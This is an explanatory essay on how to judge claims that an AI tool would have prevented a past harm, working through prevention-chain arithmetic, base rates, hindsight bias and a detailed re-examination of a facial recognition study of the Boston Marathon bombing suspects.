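# Auditing Claims That an AI Tool Would Have Prevented a Past Harm

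## What a claim of prevented harm has to show

In December 2024 the software company Primer published a web page titled *How AI could have prevented the Manda Bay attack*, about an assault on a US base in Kenya that had killed three Americans almost five years earlier. Other vendors have published similar pieces. Scylla's "hypothetical case study", *How Technology Could Have Altered the Maine Mass Shooting Timeline*, is about the October 2023 shooting in Lewiston, Maine, in which a gunman killed 18 people. Journalists tend to be more careful. After a man drove a truck into a New Orleans crowd on New Year's Day 2025 and killed 14 people, Axios' *Why "lone actors" are so hard to find* (2025) suggested only that the right technology "may one day" give the police enough warning to stop such attacks.

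A counterfactual benefit claim is a statement that a tool would have prevented a harm that happened, or that it did prevent a harm that would otherwise have happened. The first kind concerns a real harm and a hypothetical use of the tool. The second kind concerns a real tool and a hypothetical harm, as when a hospital credits its new alert system with saving lives. Both kinds are used to argue for buying or deploying something, and both can be true. Vaccines and seat belts have prevented a great many deaths, although none of those deaths could be observed.

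### Two outcomes, one of them missing

Statisticians analyze such claims using potential outcomes. Each case, such as a patient or a building, has an outcome with the tool, written Y(1), and an outcome without it, written Y(0). An outcome equals 1 if the harm occurs and 0 if it does not. The tool prevents the harm in a given case exactly when Y(0) = 1 and Y(1) = 0.

Every case, however, takes only one of the two paths. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same unit, and so nobody can observe the effect on that unit. One of his examples is a fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic course. A researcher can observe her test score at the end of the year, but not the score she would have got on the old course.

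One can still estimate the missing outcome, and Holland describes two ways of doing it. The first is to assume that another case is similar enough to stand in for it. Someone who flicks a light switch up and down feels sure they know both outcomes because they assume nothing else in the room changed between flicks. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) uses identical twins, one treated and one not, assuming that genes alone determine how each would respond. A terrorist attack or fatal crash seldom has such a close match.

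Holland's other approach estimates an average effect over a population instead of the effect in a single case. This is the average of Y(1) minus the average of Y(0), and the two averages can come from different people if the groups are comparable. If a hospital switches on an alert in its best-staffed wards and compares them with the rest, it can't separate the effect of the alert from the effect of staffing. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the tool, so any other differences between the groups are due to luck and shrink as the groups grow. *Causal inference for data centric engineering* (2022) states formally that random assignment makes the treatment independent of the potential outcomes, and adds that treatments outside experiments are often not assigned at random.

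*Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu, 2020) describes a trial design for alert systems. Staff receive the alerts for one group of patients, while alerts for the other group are suppressed. The difference in outcomes is the combined effect of the alerts and what people did in response.

Even a perfect trial cannot settle whether a treatment saved a particular patient. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a hypothetical disease that kills half of untreated patients. One drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the others. A second drug cures 80% and kills 20%. On either drug 80 patients in 100 survive, against 50 with no treatment, so a trial would find 30 fewer deaths with either. But the first drug saves 30 people and kills nobody, while the second saves 40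 and kills 10 who would have lived. If a survivor says the drug saved her life, the chance that she is right is 30 in 80 on the first drug and 40 in 80 on the second, and the survival figures alone cannot show which drug she took. A trial can therefore support the claim that a tool prevents harm, but whether the tool prevented a particular harm remains a matter of probability.

### The prevention chain

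Most claims about attacks and deaths come without a trial. The advocate has a retrospective test, meaning a run of the tool on records of past events whose outcome is already known, or just a description of what the tool would have done. From there to a harm averted there are several steps, and all of them must succeed. They form a prevention chain:

harms averted = harms × P(data reach the tool) × P(flag) × P(nobody already knew) × P(someone acts in time) × P(the action works)

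Any harm the tool causes is subtracted from the result. P stands for probability, and each factor is conditional on those before it. For example, P(flag) is the probability of a flag given that the data arrived.

A claim of prevented harm can fail at the first step, detection. In January 2025 an attacker opened fire at a Nashville high school whose cameras fed an AI gun detector, and two people died, including the attacker. The system raised no alarm, and a wounded student is suing the manufacturer. *Un superviviente de un tiroteo escolar demanda a la empresa cuya IA* (Luis A., 2026) reports a district spokesman's explanation that the attacker was not close enough to the cameras for an accurate reading. The detector may be very good at recognising pistols, but that made no difference in this case.

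A retrospective test measures P(flag). The next factor, whether anybody already knew, is easier to forget. In *When is using AI the rational choice?*, Lehner and Yeo (2025) sort the results of AI-assisted decisions by what the same person would have decided unaided. In their illustrative figures, 200 out of 1,000 patients have cancer, and a clinician finds 160 of them with the AI but would have found 145 without it. The added benefit, meaning what the tool achieves beyond what people would have achieved without it, is therefore 15 cancers, which is the 25 found because of the AI less the 10 missed because of it. The factor "nobody already knew" is a little crude, since a flag can sometimes prompt people to act on a danger they had noticed but not acted on, and the calculation should count that as an added benefit.

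A claim of prevented harm also has to show that someone would have acted on what the tool detected, and that the action would have stopped the harm. Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých* reports that OpenAI blocked the later attacker's account eight months before a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in which eight people died, but did not alert the police. The company had noticed something, but nothing that followed stopped the attack. Nobody can say with any confidence whether a call to the police would have stopped it, because police can visit someone, find no grounds for detention and leave.

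The conditions on each factor matter. Even if half of all attackers were unknown to the police, that would not justify putting 0.5 into the chain, because the attackers a tool flags are likely to have left the plainest traces, and the police are more likely to have come across them already. Schuler and colleagues make a similar point about the last factor. Some high-risk patients respond to treatment, and others are too ill for it to help. If two alert systems catch equal numbers of patients, the one that catches mostly patients who are too ill to be helped will save far fewer.

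The claim that a tool "could have prevented" a harm is true as long as no factor in the chain is zero. It is much weaker than the claim that the tool "would have prevented" the harm, which requires every factor to be close to one.

### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are made up. Suppose that a certain kind of harm happens 100 times a year, and that the five factors are 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4.

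| Step | Factor | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| Harms without the tool | | 100 |
| Data reach the tool | 0.8 | 80 |
| The tool flags the case | 0.7 | 56 |
| Nobody already knew | 0.5 | 28 |
| Someone acts in time | 0.5 | 14 |
| The action works | 0.4 | 5.6 |

The tool averts 5.6 of every 100 harms, although its advocate can truthfully say that it flags 70% of the cases it sees. Its capture rate, the share of all actual harms that it flags (statisticians call this sensitivity), is 56%. These figures are consistent, but a buyer who hears "70%" and pictures 70 of every 100 harms averted overestimates the benefit by a factor of more than twelve. The share of harms averted is low because it is the product of five middling factors.

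Schuler and colleagues reach the same conclusion in medicine. They argue that the number of harms a tool correctly flags in old records is the most it could prevent, since some harms happen despite the warning and a harm without a flag happens as before. The estimate of harms prevented is that number times (1 − ρ), where ρ is the risk with the intervention divided by the risk without it. In the invented example, the last three factors multiply to 0.1, so ρ is 0.9.

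To see how far the ceiling can lie above the true number of harms prevented, Schuler's team built a simulation in which the "patients" are points drifting along a line under a random wind. A point comes to harm when it crosses a mark, and the treatment is a push in the other direction, which can come too late if the point is already moving fast. The team counted correct flags on recorded data, then ran a simulated trial with 1,000 patients in each group. When the alarm went off at a predicted risk of 20%, there were 702 correct flags in the records and 606 harms prevented in the trial. At 40% the figures were 348 and 74, and at 60% they were 98 and zero. At 80% the trial showed 27 harms prevented against 13 correct flags, which must be chance. At the stricter settings, the alarm presumably went off only once the danger was plain, when the push no longer helped. Someone with only the recorded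 data could not have used the ceiling to tell the good setting from the useless one.

### False alarms and the base rate

So far the example has counted only people who come to harm. A tool in use also has to judge everybody else.

If the 100 cases came from a population of 1,000,000, the base rate, meaning how common the harm is in the whole group on which the tool would be used, would be 0.01%. If the tool also wrongly flagged 1% of the 999,900 people who would never come to harm or do any, it would produce 9,999 false flags alongside the 56 true ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, would be 56 out of 10,055, or about 0.6%. An investigator would have to check about 180 flags, on average, to find one real case.

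The tool's precision is low because the harm is rare, even though a 1% error rate would be low in many settings. If the harm were ten times as common, the same tool would produce 560 true flags and 9,990 false ones, for a precision of about 5%. If someone tested it on 100 records of disasters and 100 uneventful ones, all with good data, it would flag 70 of the first group and one of the second, for a precision of almost 99%. A retrospective test that draws half its records from disasters will therefore show a much higher precision than users would see in practice.

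The trade-off also appears in hospitals, where the harm is more common. Schuler and colleagues also ran a real model, the Advanced Alert Monitor, over past hospital stays. The model gives each inpatient an hourly score for the risk of an unplanned move to intensive care or death on the ward. If only the first alert in each stay is counted, a threshold of 4% would have set off 61,753 alerts, of which 8,351 came before an actual deterioration, a precision of about 14%. Lowering the threshold to 1% would have caught 14,626 deteriorations but set off 248,356 alerts, reducing precision to about 6%.

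A tool with low precision can still be useful. In the invented population, the tool's 10,055 flags include 56 real cases, while the same number of people picked at random would include about one. If a flag leads to a leaflet or a phone call, the tool may be well worth using. If it leads to armed police, the tool is harder to justify. Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, reports that an AI detection system in one school district identified six real firearms, while a similar system elsewhere mistook a bag of chips for a weapon and brought in the police. The last step in the chain subtracts the harm done by such false alarms. With 9,999 people wrongly flagged and 5.6 harms averted, the tool's net benefit falls to zero once about one in 1,800 of those people suffers a harm as serious as the ones averted.

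False alarms also lower the chance that someone acts in time. If staff can look into only 2,000 of the 10,055 flags and cannot tell which are the true ones, they will reach about a fifth of the true cases. That chance then falls from 0.5 to 0.2 at best, and the harms averted fall from 5.6 to 2.2.

A trial would settle the matter without guessing at the factors, but rarity makes a trial difficult too. Having the usual 80% chance of detecting a drop from 100 harms per million to 94.4, at the 5% significance level, would take nearly 50 million people in each group. Trials are practical for common harms in hospitals but not for massacres, so people are strongly tempted to argue from the one case that everybody remembers.

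### Hindsight and the famous case

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome, once it is known, as having been more predictable than it was. The classic demonstration is Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), which reprints experiments he first published in 1975.

Fischhoff's subjects, students in Israel, read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, followed by four possible endings. One group was not told how the event ended. Each of four other groups was told that a different one of the endings had happened, so three of the four were told something false. Everyone then estimated how probable each ending had been, judging from the passage. Students who were not told the ending put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average, compared with 57.2% among those told that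 the British had won. For a Gurkha victory, which never happened, the averages were 21.3% among students not told the ending and 38.4% among those told that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In all 24, students who had been told an ending rated it more probable than students who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The reports also changed which facts seemed to matter. One line in the passage said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Readers who believed the British had won rated it much more relevant than did readers who were given no ending. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear."

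Two further experiments apply directly to the prevention chain. In one, Fischhoff told 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending. The bias barely shrank, to 9.2 points. In the other, students guessed how peers who did not know the ending had answered, and the bias was 8.7 points. An advocate does something very similar when he estimates whether a duty officer who saw the tool's flag, but did not know what was coming, would have acted on it.

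The size of hindsight bias is unsettled. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the experiment in which subjects try to ignore the outcome, with 890 people, and found a clear bias, averaging 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a pooled estimate of 0.12 and an interval from 0.07 to 0.37. A catalogue of replications, FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists a second failure, by Pinto in 2024, but its summary matches Seda's almost word for word, and the two may well describe one sample. The wider literature is less divided. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, counted more than 800 papers, including work on terrorist attacks and medical diagnoses. Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) concludes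 that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct what they knew at the time might.

Even if a program has never seen the outcome, the people who set up its test know what happened. They know which attack to look at, which reports out of thousands to load, and which setting makes the alarm go off. Hindsight selection means choosing the case, data or settings with knowledge of how things turned out. It can make a mediocre tool look very good at prediction, even if nobody intends to deceive.

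Even if a careful test shows that the tool would have flagged the famous attacker, that is weak evidence of how often the tool would be right. The case is famous because the harm happened, so it comes from the 100 people who cause harm and gives no information about false alarms among the other 999,900. A rule that flagged all million people would have flagged him too. As evidence of the capture rate, it is a single case that somebody chose after seeing the result. The invented tool flags 56 harms a year, so its maker can cite any of those 56 cases, although the tool would have changed the outcome in only five or six, and its critics can cite any of the 44 it missed.

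One vivid case can just as easily lead people to abandon a good tool. Lehner and Yeo describe a September 2023 report that compared Cruise's self-driving taxis in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers and found that the taxis were at fault in 94% fewer accidents. About a week later, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise taxi, which stopped, then pulled over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet. A person at the wheel would not have done that. California withdrew the company's licence, and about a year later General Motors gave up on self-driving taxis. The accident did not contradict the overall safety figures, but on Lehner and Yeo's account those figures seem to have played little part in the decision.

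## The Boston Marathon bombing and the facial recognition re-run

On 15 April 2013, two bombs exploded near the finish line of the Boston Marathon, killing three people and injuring about 260. Thousands of spectators had been filming the race and surveillance cameras covered the street, so somebody had almost certainly recorded the bombers. Many people expected a computer to identify them from the footage. On 18 April, The Philadelphia Inquirer suggested in *In search for a suspect, high tech takes over* (2013) that facial recognition might be one of the most powerful tools investigators had for identifying a person in an image.

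In the actual investigation, people identified the bombers. According to PBS's *The Limits of Facial Recognition*, investigators went through hundreds of hours of video looking for anyone who stood out. The break came when Jeff Bauman, a spectator who had lost both legs in the blast, wrote a note from his hospital bed about a man with a bag who had looked right at him. The Fiscal Times' *Boston Bombers Caught by Cops, Community, Cameras* (2013) reports 2,000 other leads. Using Bauman's description, investigators picked out a man in a black cap and followed him from frame to frame until a second man, in a white cap, appeared. They could not name either man, so on 18 April the FBI released the pictures and asked the public for help. The men were Tamerlan Tsarnaev and his younger brother Dzhokhar, and press accounts credit their aunt with one of the tips that named them.

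Facial recognition had apparently contributed nothing. The Washington Post, quoted in Dice Insights' *Crowdsourcing, Facial Recognition Failed in Boston Bombing Aftermath* (2013), reported that the Boston police commissioner, Edward Davis, "said he was told" that the software did not identify the men. The newspaper itself added that the technology had found nothing although both men's pictures were in official databases. Dzhokhar had a Massachusetts driving licence, and Tamerlan had been the subject of an FBI investigation. Salon then printed the newspaper's comment as a quotation from Davis, which made a second-hand remark seem like an official verdict.

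Better evidence comes from the FBI. *FBI moves ahead with massive face recognition project, despite disastrous operational failure*, a Privacy SOS blog post by the ACLU of Massachusetts, quotes an FBI official named Bresson as saying, "We attempted to use the facial-recognition technology, but it didn't work." He was not sure why. The pictures may have been too poor for any software of the time. The software may also have searched a collection that held neither brother, or ranked the right man too low, say 400th, for anyone to reach him.

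### Five faces against a million

Two computer scientists at Michigan State University tried to find out what the software of the day could have done. They published their results in *A Case Study on Unconstrained Facial Recognition* (Klontz and Jain, 2013) on 22 May, five weeks after the bombing. "Unconstrained" means that the person in the picture was not posing for it.

Klontz and Jain cropped five faces from the pictures the FBI had released. Two showed Tamerlan in sunglasses and three showed Dzhokhar, although one of those three looks like an enhanced copy of another. They also collected six photographs known to show the brothers. Tamerlan's were a booking photograph from a 2009 arrest in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and two pictures from his boxing career. Dzhokhar's were a picture the FBI released after identifying him, a high school graduation photograph, and a picture from a police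 "wanted" flyer. They mixed these six into one million mugshots from the sheriff's office of Pinellas County, Florida, which are public records there.

Three commercial programs then searched the collection for each face. Two of them, NEC's NeoFace and Cognitec's FaceVACS, had come first and third in a 2010 test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In that test, which used 1.6 million booking photographs, NeoFace ranked the right person first 92% of the time and FaceVACS 83%. Police forces widely used the third program, PittPatt. Klontz and Jain assumed that officers would crop the faces by hand, and for the two pictures of Tamerlan they had to mark the eyes for FaceVACS.

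A search like this returns a ranked list of photographs, not a name. The program compares the crowd image with every photograph in the collection (the "gallery"), gives each pair a similarity score, and sorts the gallery from most to least similar. A photograph's rank is its place in that list. Rank one means the right person's photograph had the highest score, and rank 5,000 means 4,999 other photographs scored higher. Sorting a million photographs at random would put the right one at about rank 500,000 on average.

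PittPatt could not process either picture of Tamerlan, which left 39 comparisons between a crowd image and a true photograph. NeoFace produced the only rank-one match among the 39, between a crowd image of Dzhokhar and his graduation photograph. The table gives each photograph's best rank across all programs and individual crowd images.

| Photograph in the gallery | Best rank, full gallery | Best rank, filtered gallery |
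|---|---|---|
| Tamerlan, 2009 booking photograph | 116,342 | 17,858 |
| Tamerlan, with a boxing trophy, 2010 | 12,446 | 1,746 |
| Tamerlan, after a boxing match, 2009 | 87,501 | 13,253 |
| Dzhokhar, picture released by the FBI | 139 | 19 |
| Dzhokhar, graduation photograph | 1 | 1 |
| Dzhokhar, "wanted" flyer | 3,353 | 253 |

For the filtered search, Klontz and Jain first discarded everyone who did not fit a rough description. They kept white men aged 20 to 30 for Tamerlan and white men aged 15 to 25 for Dzhokhar, which cut the gallery to 174,718 and 131,462 photographs respectively. Most of the improvement comes simply from having fewer photographs to beat. Tamerlan's booking photograph climbed by almost 100,000 places but was still about a tenth of the way down the list. (At least one printed figure is presumably a slip. FaceVACS's rank for one pairing gets worse after filtering, from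 51,143rd to 109,150th, which should not happen when a filter only removes rivals.)

Klontz and Jain also added the scores from two crowd images of the same man. With NeoFace, the FBI's picture of Dzhokhar rose from 213th place to 74th in the full gallery, while his graduation photograph fell from first to third. Tamerlan's booking photograph fell to 217,761st because the second crowd image of him was worse than the first.

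The rank-one hit was not luck, since a random sort would have had only about a four in 100,000 chance of producing one in 39 attempts. NeoFace also placed all 15 of its comparisons in the top half of the list. FaceVACS did so in only six of 15, no better than chance, and all six were of Dzhokhar. So a buyer could not have assumed that a particular product would work just because facial recognition works in general, even if that product had done well on mugshots.

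### The photograph that matched

The graduation photograph came from Facebook. Klontz and Jain are open about this, and take it as a sign that police might gain from searching several kinds of database. But they knew which Facebook photograph to add because it came to light after the brothers' names did, which makes this an almost pure case of hindsight selection. Without that photograph, the best result in the full gallery is PittPatt's rank 139.

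An investigator without hindsight would have had to search everybody's Facebook pictures, and the service had more than a billion users. Such a search was conceivable, since Facebook already used software that recognised faces to help users tag their friends. It is unclear whether the graduation photograph would still have come first. No stranger among a million mugshots ranked above it, but when something fails to happen in a million tries, its true rate could still be as high as about three in a million, at the usual 95% level of confidence. At that rate, as many as 3,000 strangers among a billion photographs could rank ahead of Dzhokhar. The real number could also be zero, and a gallery of one million is too small to distinguish these possibilities.

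The age filter has a similar weakness. Dzhokhar was 19. An investigator who guessed that the man in the white cap was in his twenties would have set the filter to 20 to 30 and excluded him. Klontz and Jain's range of 15 to 25 is a reasonable guess from the picture, but they already knew his age when they chose it.

Officials held Dzhokhar's driving licence photograph, Tamerlan's booking photograph and whatever the immigration service had kept. Of these, only the booking photograph was certainly in the experiment, and it did badly. Klontz and Jain give no origin for the picture of Dzhokhar that the FBI released. If it came from an official file, its ranks of 139 in the full gallery and 19 after filtering are the study's most relevant results. They are less striking than a rank-one hit, but they would be a fairer measure of what a police search could have found.

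The gallery was also much too small. No account of the investigation gives the size of the collection the FBI searched, but Privacy SOS, citing the Electronic Frontier Foundation, reported that the bureau's new system would soon hold 52 million faces. If those faces resembled the ones in the Florida collection, each rank would grow in proportion to the gallery. NeoFace's 213th place for the FBI's picture would become roughly 11,000th, and 19th place in the filtered search roughly 1,000th. Tamerlan's booking photograph would rank about six millionth.

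### Eighty-eight hours

Klontz and Jain call the investigation a missed opportunity. Their timeline marks an 88-hour window in which facial recognition could have helped, from the explosions to when the authorities positively identified the suspects. The length is right, but facial recognition could not have helped during much of that time.

| Time | Hours after the bombs | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April, 2:49 p.m. | 0 | The bombs explode |
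| 17 April, afternoon | about 48 | Investigators single out the suspects on video |
| 18 April, 5:10 p.m. | 74 | The FBI releases the pictures |
| 18 April, 10:30 to 10:48 p.m. | 80 | The brothers have shot an MIT police officer and hijacked a car |
| 19 April, about 1:35 a.m. | 83 | Tamerlan dies after a gunfight with police |
| 19 April, 6:45 a.m. | 88 | Positive identification |
| 19 April, about 8:45 p.m. | 102 | Police capture Dzhokhar |

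The first two days don't count toward the time facial recognition could have saved, because investigators had no particular face to search for. Privacy SOS dates the breakthrough to the afternoon of Wednesday, 17 April, and reports in another post that the FBI received an image of both men that day. Software could in principle have run on every face in every video from the first evening, but it would have returned the names of thousands of spectators. Investigators singled out one face only through the search by eye and Bauman's note.

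The last eight hours also don't count toward preventing harm, because by then the brothers had killed Sean Collier, the MIT officer, and one brother was dead for the last five of them. If usable pictures existed from about 3 p.m. on 17 April, a match had to come within about 31 hours to save Collier, and within about 26 to make the public appeal unnecessary.

A search that begins with a picture of the bomber at the scene could not have prevented the bombing, but it might have identified him and prevented what he did next. Besides Collier's death, transit police officer Richard Donohue suffered critical gunshot wounds, and the authorities asked residents of several towns to stay indoors for most of a day. Dzhokhar reportedly told investigators that the brothers had also meant to drive to New York and set off their remaining explosives in Times Square. That attack would have done much more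 harm, and the police prevented it without facial recognition.

There is a good argument on the other side, which depends on how the police did get the brothers' names. Klontz and Jain report the belief that releasing the pictures provoked the brothers into further violence. If a database search had worked on the Wednesday night, detectives could have looked for them without alerting them, which a public appeal cannot do. The added benefit of a match could therefore have included avoiding the harm caused by the appeal.

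### What the police would have done with a list

If an analyst had run the five crowd images through the three programs on the evening of 17 April, PittPatt would have rejected two of the images, leaving 13 candidate lists. Each list has a top match whether or not the right man is in the gallery. In the full-gallery search, 12 of the 13 top matches were not the bombers.

Police do not normally act on the top match alone. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives investigation after a crime as the standard example of a use where human reviewers look through the most similar candidates. Automated uses, such as boarding an aircraft, need a score threshold instead because nobody is there to catch errors.

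If the analyst had read the first 50 names on each of the 13 lists, they would have checked 650 faces, perhaps a few hours' work. With the full gallery, Dzhokhar would have appeared once, at rank one, because of a photograph from Facebook. After filtering, NeoFace ranked him in the top 50 for all three of his crowd images, and PittPatt did so for one. Without the graduation photograph, he would still have appeared on two of the 13 filtered lists, at 19th and 28th place, and Tamerlan would have appeared on none.

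This is the best case for the software, and it is reasonably strong, because one correct lead can be enough if a person checks it. An analyst who noticed the same young man, Dzhokhar, on several lists would have had a reason to look into him, and doing so would quickly have turned up an older brother on whom the FBI had a file. Finding either brother would probably have led to both, so the software's failure to find Tamerlan is a weaker objection than it seems.

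But the analyst also has to recognise the right face among 650, many of which the software chose because they look like the suspect. NIST's tests, including the *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018), which used photographs of 12.3 million people, leave out this human review. And a resemblance is only a reason to investigate. Detectives would have had to find out where Dzhokhar had been on the Monday, locate him and his brother, and approach two men who had a gun and more bombs, all by Thursday evening. The approach could have gone well, or it could have started the gunfight a day earlier in a different street.

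False leads waste time and hurt people. On the day of the bombing, the police held a Saudi man who seemed to be behaving suspiciously. They questioned him for nearly five hours and searched his apartment before ruling him out, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Road to Boston* (2014). Jain has argued that good facial recognition would spare innocent people this sort of treatment. It could not have spared this man, since there was no picture of the bombers to compare him with until two days later. It might have helped the people whom news outlets and social media users wrongly accused. The FBI published the pictures partly because of those accusations. But about 649 of the people on a list of 650 lookalikes could have been wrongly suspected, and the list would have gone to detectives who already had more evidence than they could easily handle.

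A candidate list would have had to beat the public appeal, which identified the brothers within about 14 hours. Klontz and Jain mention a 2011 hockey riot in Vancouver, after which investigators put photographs of participants online and asked for names. The effort led to charges against 221 people, while a proposal to use facial recognition failed on privacy grounds. Police also published pictures after the London riots that year, and automated matching was largely unsuccessful. People are very good at recognising a face they already know in a bad photograph, and a big enough appeal will usually reach some of those people.

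### From "not yet" to "What if?"

Klontz and Jain concluded cautiously that even NeoFace was probably not yet accurate enough for "lights out" use, meaning use without a person in charge. They thought such programs could potentially help police catch suspects in time with a human checking, several crowd images and a demographic filter. Their abstract is bolder, opening with the missed opportunity and then reporting the rank-one hit without mentioning that the matching photograph came from Facebook.

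Two days after the paper, the university put out a press release, Oswald (2013), *Facial-recognition technology proves its mettle*. It reports that researchers could "quickly identify" one of the suspects from law enforcement video. It quotes Jain's admission that the older brother could not be matched well enough and mentions that technical improvements are still needed. But it leaves out the graduation photograph, which is the main reason to doubt that the police could have got the same result.

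By the end of June the trade press had picked up the story from NEC, the vendor. Police Magazine ran it under the headline *NEC Solution Identifies Boston Marathon Bombing Suspect* (2013) and asked in the subheading "What If?" police had applied the software to recent high-profile incidents. According to NEC, NeoFace had consistently produced highly accurate matching scores, but its 15 ranks in the full gallery had a median of 12,446. NEC's account also describes a search against a million booking photographs, leaving readers to assume that Dzhokhar's was one of them.

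An NEC vice president, Raffie Beroukhim, told the press that the result was significant because the test had simulated a real crime scene, including its poor images. The crowd images were realistic, but the gallery was not. Below Biometric Update's article *NeoFace identifies Dzhokhar Tsarnaev in MSU marathon bombing simulation study*, a reader commented that the authorities had not needed to ask for the public's help and lock down the city. That was the reader's own inference, and no researcher had claimed it.

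### The software of 2013 and the software of today

Citing Boston today as proof that facial recognition does not work would be just as wrong, because the programs that Klontz and Jain tested are long obsolete. In 2010 the best program in NIST's test missed 8% of people in a gallery of 1.6 million. Within a decade NIST was reporting miss rates close to 0.1% among 12 million people, for the most accurate programs and good portrait photographs. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had come first in all of NIST's mugshot tests, the largest with 12 million identities, and had cut its errors on border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* gives NEC's newer software a miss rate of 0.15%, with one search in 1,000 producing a false match.

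Those figures come from photographs of people standing still for a camera. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributes its low error rates to mostly excellent mugshots, taken with an attendant present. Crowd pictures are harder, and the best guide to them is a separate NIST test on video of moving people. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) compared the best program of 2015 with the best of 2024 on the same footage, allowing each only a fixed number of false alarms.

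| Footage | People in gallery | Missed, best of 2015 | Missed, best of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 48,000 | 9% | 0% |
| Luggage area | 4,800 | 45% | 0% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 24% | 3% |
| Airport concourse | 48,000 | 35% | 5% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 26% | 1% |
| News video | 935 | 62% | 20% |

This is a huge improvement in the same conditions in which the software failed in Boston. The public space and the news video are probably closest to the marathon. The news footage remains hard because faces often turn far to the side and the reference pictures are also casual. But even the largest gallery holds only 48,000 people, a thousandth of the FBI's planned collection. The table also shows only the best of 31 programs from 11 developers, and Hom and colleagues stress that the choice of program matters a great deal.

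Even a program with a better score still needs a person to check its matches. NIST found that in at least 5% of images, the right photograph comes first but with a score so weak that true and false matches look alike. Error rates also differ between groups. In one of NIST's examples, a program raised false alarms for East Asian women about 200 times as often as for European women. A police force that searched a large gallery with such a program would get far more false leads about some groups than others.

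The claim that facial recognition would have identified the bombers in April 2013 is separate from the claim that the facial recognition of 2026 would identify men photographed as they were. The first has little support for Tamerlan and a little more for Dzhokhar. The second is likely to be true of Dzhokhar, whose face was uncovered, and much less certain for Tamerlan, who wore a cap and sunglasses. A fair test would run a current program on the crowd images as they stood on 17 April, with a gallery of tens of millions containing only photographs that officials held at the time. It would also have to prevent leakage, which occurs when a tool tested on a past event has already been given information about the outcome. Named pictures of the brothers have been all over the internet since 2013, and a program trained on faces from the web may have learned theirs.

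### What officials knew before the bombs

To prevent the bombing itself, a camera would have had to recognise Tamerlan on his way to the finish line, and an officer would have needed a reason to stop him. Recognising him would be difficult even with today's software, because at one false match per 1,000 searches, a crowd of 500,000 would produce about 500 false alarms. Whether an officer would have had a reason to stop him depends on the information the authorities already had about him, which was quite a lot.

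According to the House Homeland Security Committee, Russia's security service wrote to the FBI in 2011 that Tamerlan had become radicalised and might join extremists in Russia. The FBI's task force in Boston checked databases and interviewed him and his parents. It found no link to terrorism and closed its assessment that June. A border alert remained on his name, and in January 2012 it sent an officer on the task force a notice that Tamerlan was about to fly to Moscow. The officer viewed the notice, but there is no record of whether he passed it on to the agent who had handled the case. Tamerlan spent six months in Russia and came back without extra screening.

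A second alert, which the CIA had requested, asked border officers to detain Tamerlan for further inspection whether or not they thought the match was exact. But it spelled his name "Tsarnayev" and had the wrong year of birth, so the computer never matched it to him. The one clear software failure before the attack was in matching names. Better matching was available, and the border agency installed a new component for Russian names in May 2013, less than a month after the bombing. It is harder to say whether this would have changed anything. An officer who took Tamerlan aside at the airport in July 2012, nine months before the attack, would have met a returning resident whom the FBI had already cleared.

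The official reviews disagreed about how much this mattered. The Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community, CIA, DOJ and DHS (2014) carried out a joint review. The Hill's *Justice report avoids faulting agencies for Boston bombing* quotes their overall finding that the agencies "generally shared information and followed procedures appropriately", but notes that they also found failures to vet Tamerlan properly. The director of the National Counterterrorism Center wrote, in a letter that Courthouse News quotes, that the review had found nothing that would have led to the discovery of the plot. He ran one of the agencies under review, so he had an interest in that answer.

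The House committee's majority staff, who had been disputing access to records with the FBI for months, were more critical. They pointed out that after his return Tamerlan posted extremist videos and disrupted services at his mosque, and that a second assessment might have found evidence of radicalisation. But FBI officials told them that the trip alone would not have justified reopening the case. Nobody reported the outbursts at the mosque to the authorities until after the bombing. Davis testified that he would have liked to know about the Russian warning, but that his department might not have acted differently.

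The committee concluded that it was impossible to say with certainty that a second look would have prevented the bombing, and "equally impossible" to say that it could not have. Both statements are true, but "could have prevented" is a much weaker claim than "would have prevented." A second look would have prevented the bombing only if an agent had seen the alert and had grounds to reopen the file, evidence of a plot had existed at the time of the search, and an arrest had followed before April 2013.

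## Missed warnings before 9/11 and the Manda Bay attack

Several of the men who hijacked four airliners on 11 September 2001 were in official files before the attack, as Tamerlan Tsarnaev was before his. The usual explanation for the failure to stop 9/11 is that the US government held the necessary facts but nobody "connected the dots". That makes 9/11 a natural example to use when arguing for software that joins scattered records.

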